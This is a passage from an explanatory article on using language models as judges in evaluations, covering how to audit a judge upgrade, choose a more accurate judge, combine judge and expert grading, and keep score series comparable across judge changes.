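Running the same version twice also changes some rankings, so the second question needs repeat runs as a baseline. On the full pool, all three new versions, including Qwen, fell below that baseline. A team that followed the audit strictly would therefore re-score in every case, and the recalibration that Zhang and Yang recommend for Qwen suits only teams that need averages.

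The audit's thresholds were set after most of the data had been seen, then applied unchanged to two commercial upgrades. For the upgrade from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, the audit indicated that the scale had shifted, with scores on the anchors 0.45 standard deviations lower. A check on the larger pool confirmed the direction but found a shift of 0.73 standard deviations. Recalibration cut the share of proposals that the two versions placed on opposite sides of the pass mark from 33% to 19%. The audit also recommended recalibration for a switch between two DeepSeek models, but nobody checked that result on the larger pool. The audit therefore seems useful for identifying the kind of failure, but less reliable for measuring its size.

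### Choosing a different judge

The audit by Zhang and Yang compares a new version of a judge with the old one. A team whose old judge no longer agrees with the experts also needs to know which judge is more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* gives little reason to expect the newest or largest judge to be the most accurate. Apart from the one gain among small Qwen3 judges mentioned earlier, Yang and colleagues found no clear improvement from one Qwen3 size to the next, or from one MiniMax release to the next. On one dataset, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate than the 1.7-billion-parameter one. A different judge came first on each of the three datasets of paired answers.

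More accurate judges were less biased, but the latest MiniMax release still changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Polling the same judge several times helped little. A majority vote of five runs raised the smallest Qwen3 model's accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

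The best test is to run each candidate judge on the fresh sample that triggered the alarm, since experts have already graded it. The team should choose a judge using one part of the sample and measure its agreement with the experts on the rest, because selection inflates the winner's score on the part used to choose it, as it does for the top model in a ranking.

Yang and colleagues also recommend recording how many verdicts the software could read and what it did with the others. In their own experiments with debates between judges, the program counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened. Some debates appeared to raise accuracy by about 30 points, but without that record nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the debate.

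### Returning to expert grading

If neither revising nor replacing the judge restores agreement with the experts, the experts have to take over some or all of the grading. The tax judge still agrees with the experts on 89% of answers to questions it can solve, and the other questions make up a third of the sample. If experts grade that third and the judge grades the rest, about 93% of verdicts are correct, compared with 74% when the judge grades everything.

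Another plan is to have experts review only the answers that the judge rejects. This can work well for approving single answers, because experts review only 26% of them and about 92% of final verdicts are correct. But it can be a bad way to measure progress, because the experts would approve the 54 correct answers that the judge rejected and never see the 24 wrong ones that it passed. The new model's pass rate would then be 92%, eight points too high. Dividing the work by question gives just under 85%, less than a point from the experts' 84%.

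Withdrawing the judge entirely makes sense when its verdicts carry almost no information on any large group of outputs, as with the combined verdicts that Luo and Gao audited at Meta. It also makes sense when the judge's mistakes could do serious harm and the team can't afford the expert grades needed to check it. Experts can then grade a smaller sample instead. For estimating a single average, a few hundred expert grades may be nearly as good alone as when combined with thousands of judge verdicts, as the tax example shows.

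### Keeping scores comparable over time

A new judge breaks the series of scores, even if it is better than the old one. To repair the break, the team needs to have kept the old models' outputs, so that both judges can score them. In this invented example, the judge changes between models B and C:

| Judge | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old judge | 60 | 70 | – |
| New judge | 55 | 64 | 72 |

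A chart that joined the old judge's score for B to the new judge's score for C would show a gain of two points, whereas the new judge's scores for both show a gain of eight. Because both judges scored A and B, we can also check whether the two series can be linked by adding a constant to one of them. The gains from A to B are similar under the two judges (ten and nine points). If those gains differed substantially, adding a constant would not make the series comparable.

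Such a constant can make matters worse. Suppose a team had switched its judge from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 and estimated the difference using only weak old outputs. The team would add 0.80 standard deviations to all new scores. But Gemma 4 already scored strong proposals 0.43 higher than Gemma 3 did, so the scores of strong models would end up 1.23 standard deviations too high on the old scale.

Re-scoring every stored output with the new judge avoids this and is usually affordable, since it takes no expert time. It is also better than linking each judge only to the one before, because the links' errors accumulate. If each link has an independent margin of error of two points, a chain of four links has a margin of four points. The team still has to check the new judge against the stored expert grades for each generation, because re-scoring doesn't make the judge right.

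The published chart should show both series, with a visible break where the judge changed. Each score needs the judge's version and its agreement with experts on that generation of models beside it. For the tax judge, the record might look like this, with an unchecked later model added:

| Graded models | Judge's pass rate | Estimate from expert grades | Judge-expert agreement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
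| Older models | 77% | 78% | 85% | Validated |
| New model | 74% | 84% | 74% | Below the floor of 80%, use the expert estimate |
| Next model | 79% | None yet | Not measured | Beyond the last validated generation |

Without the last two columns, the next model would seem to be five points better than the new one. It could in fact be worse, because the judge was wrong by ten points on the only recent model that experts have graded. The 79% can stay in the table as a provisional score, but the team shouldn't announce a gain until experts have graded a sample of the next model's answers.
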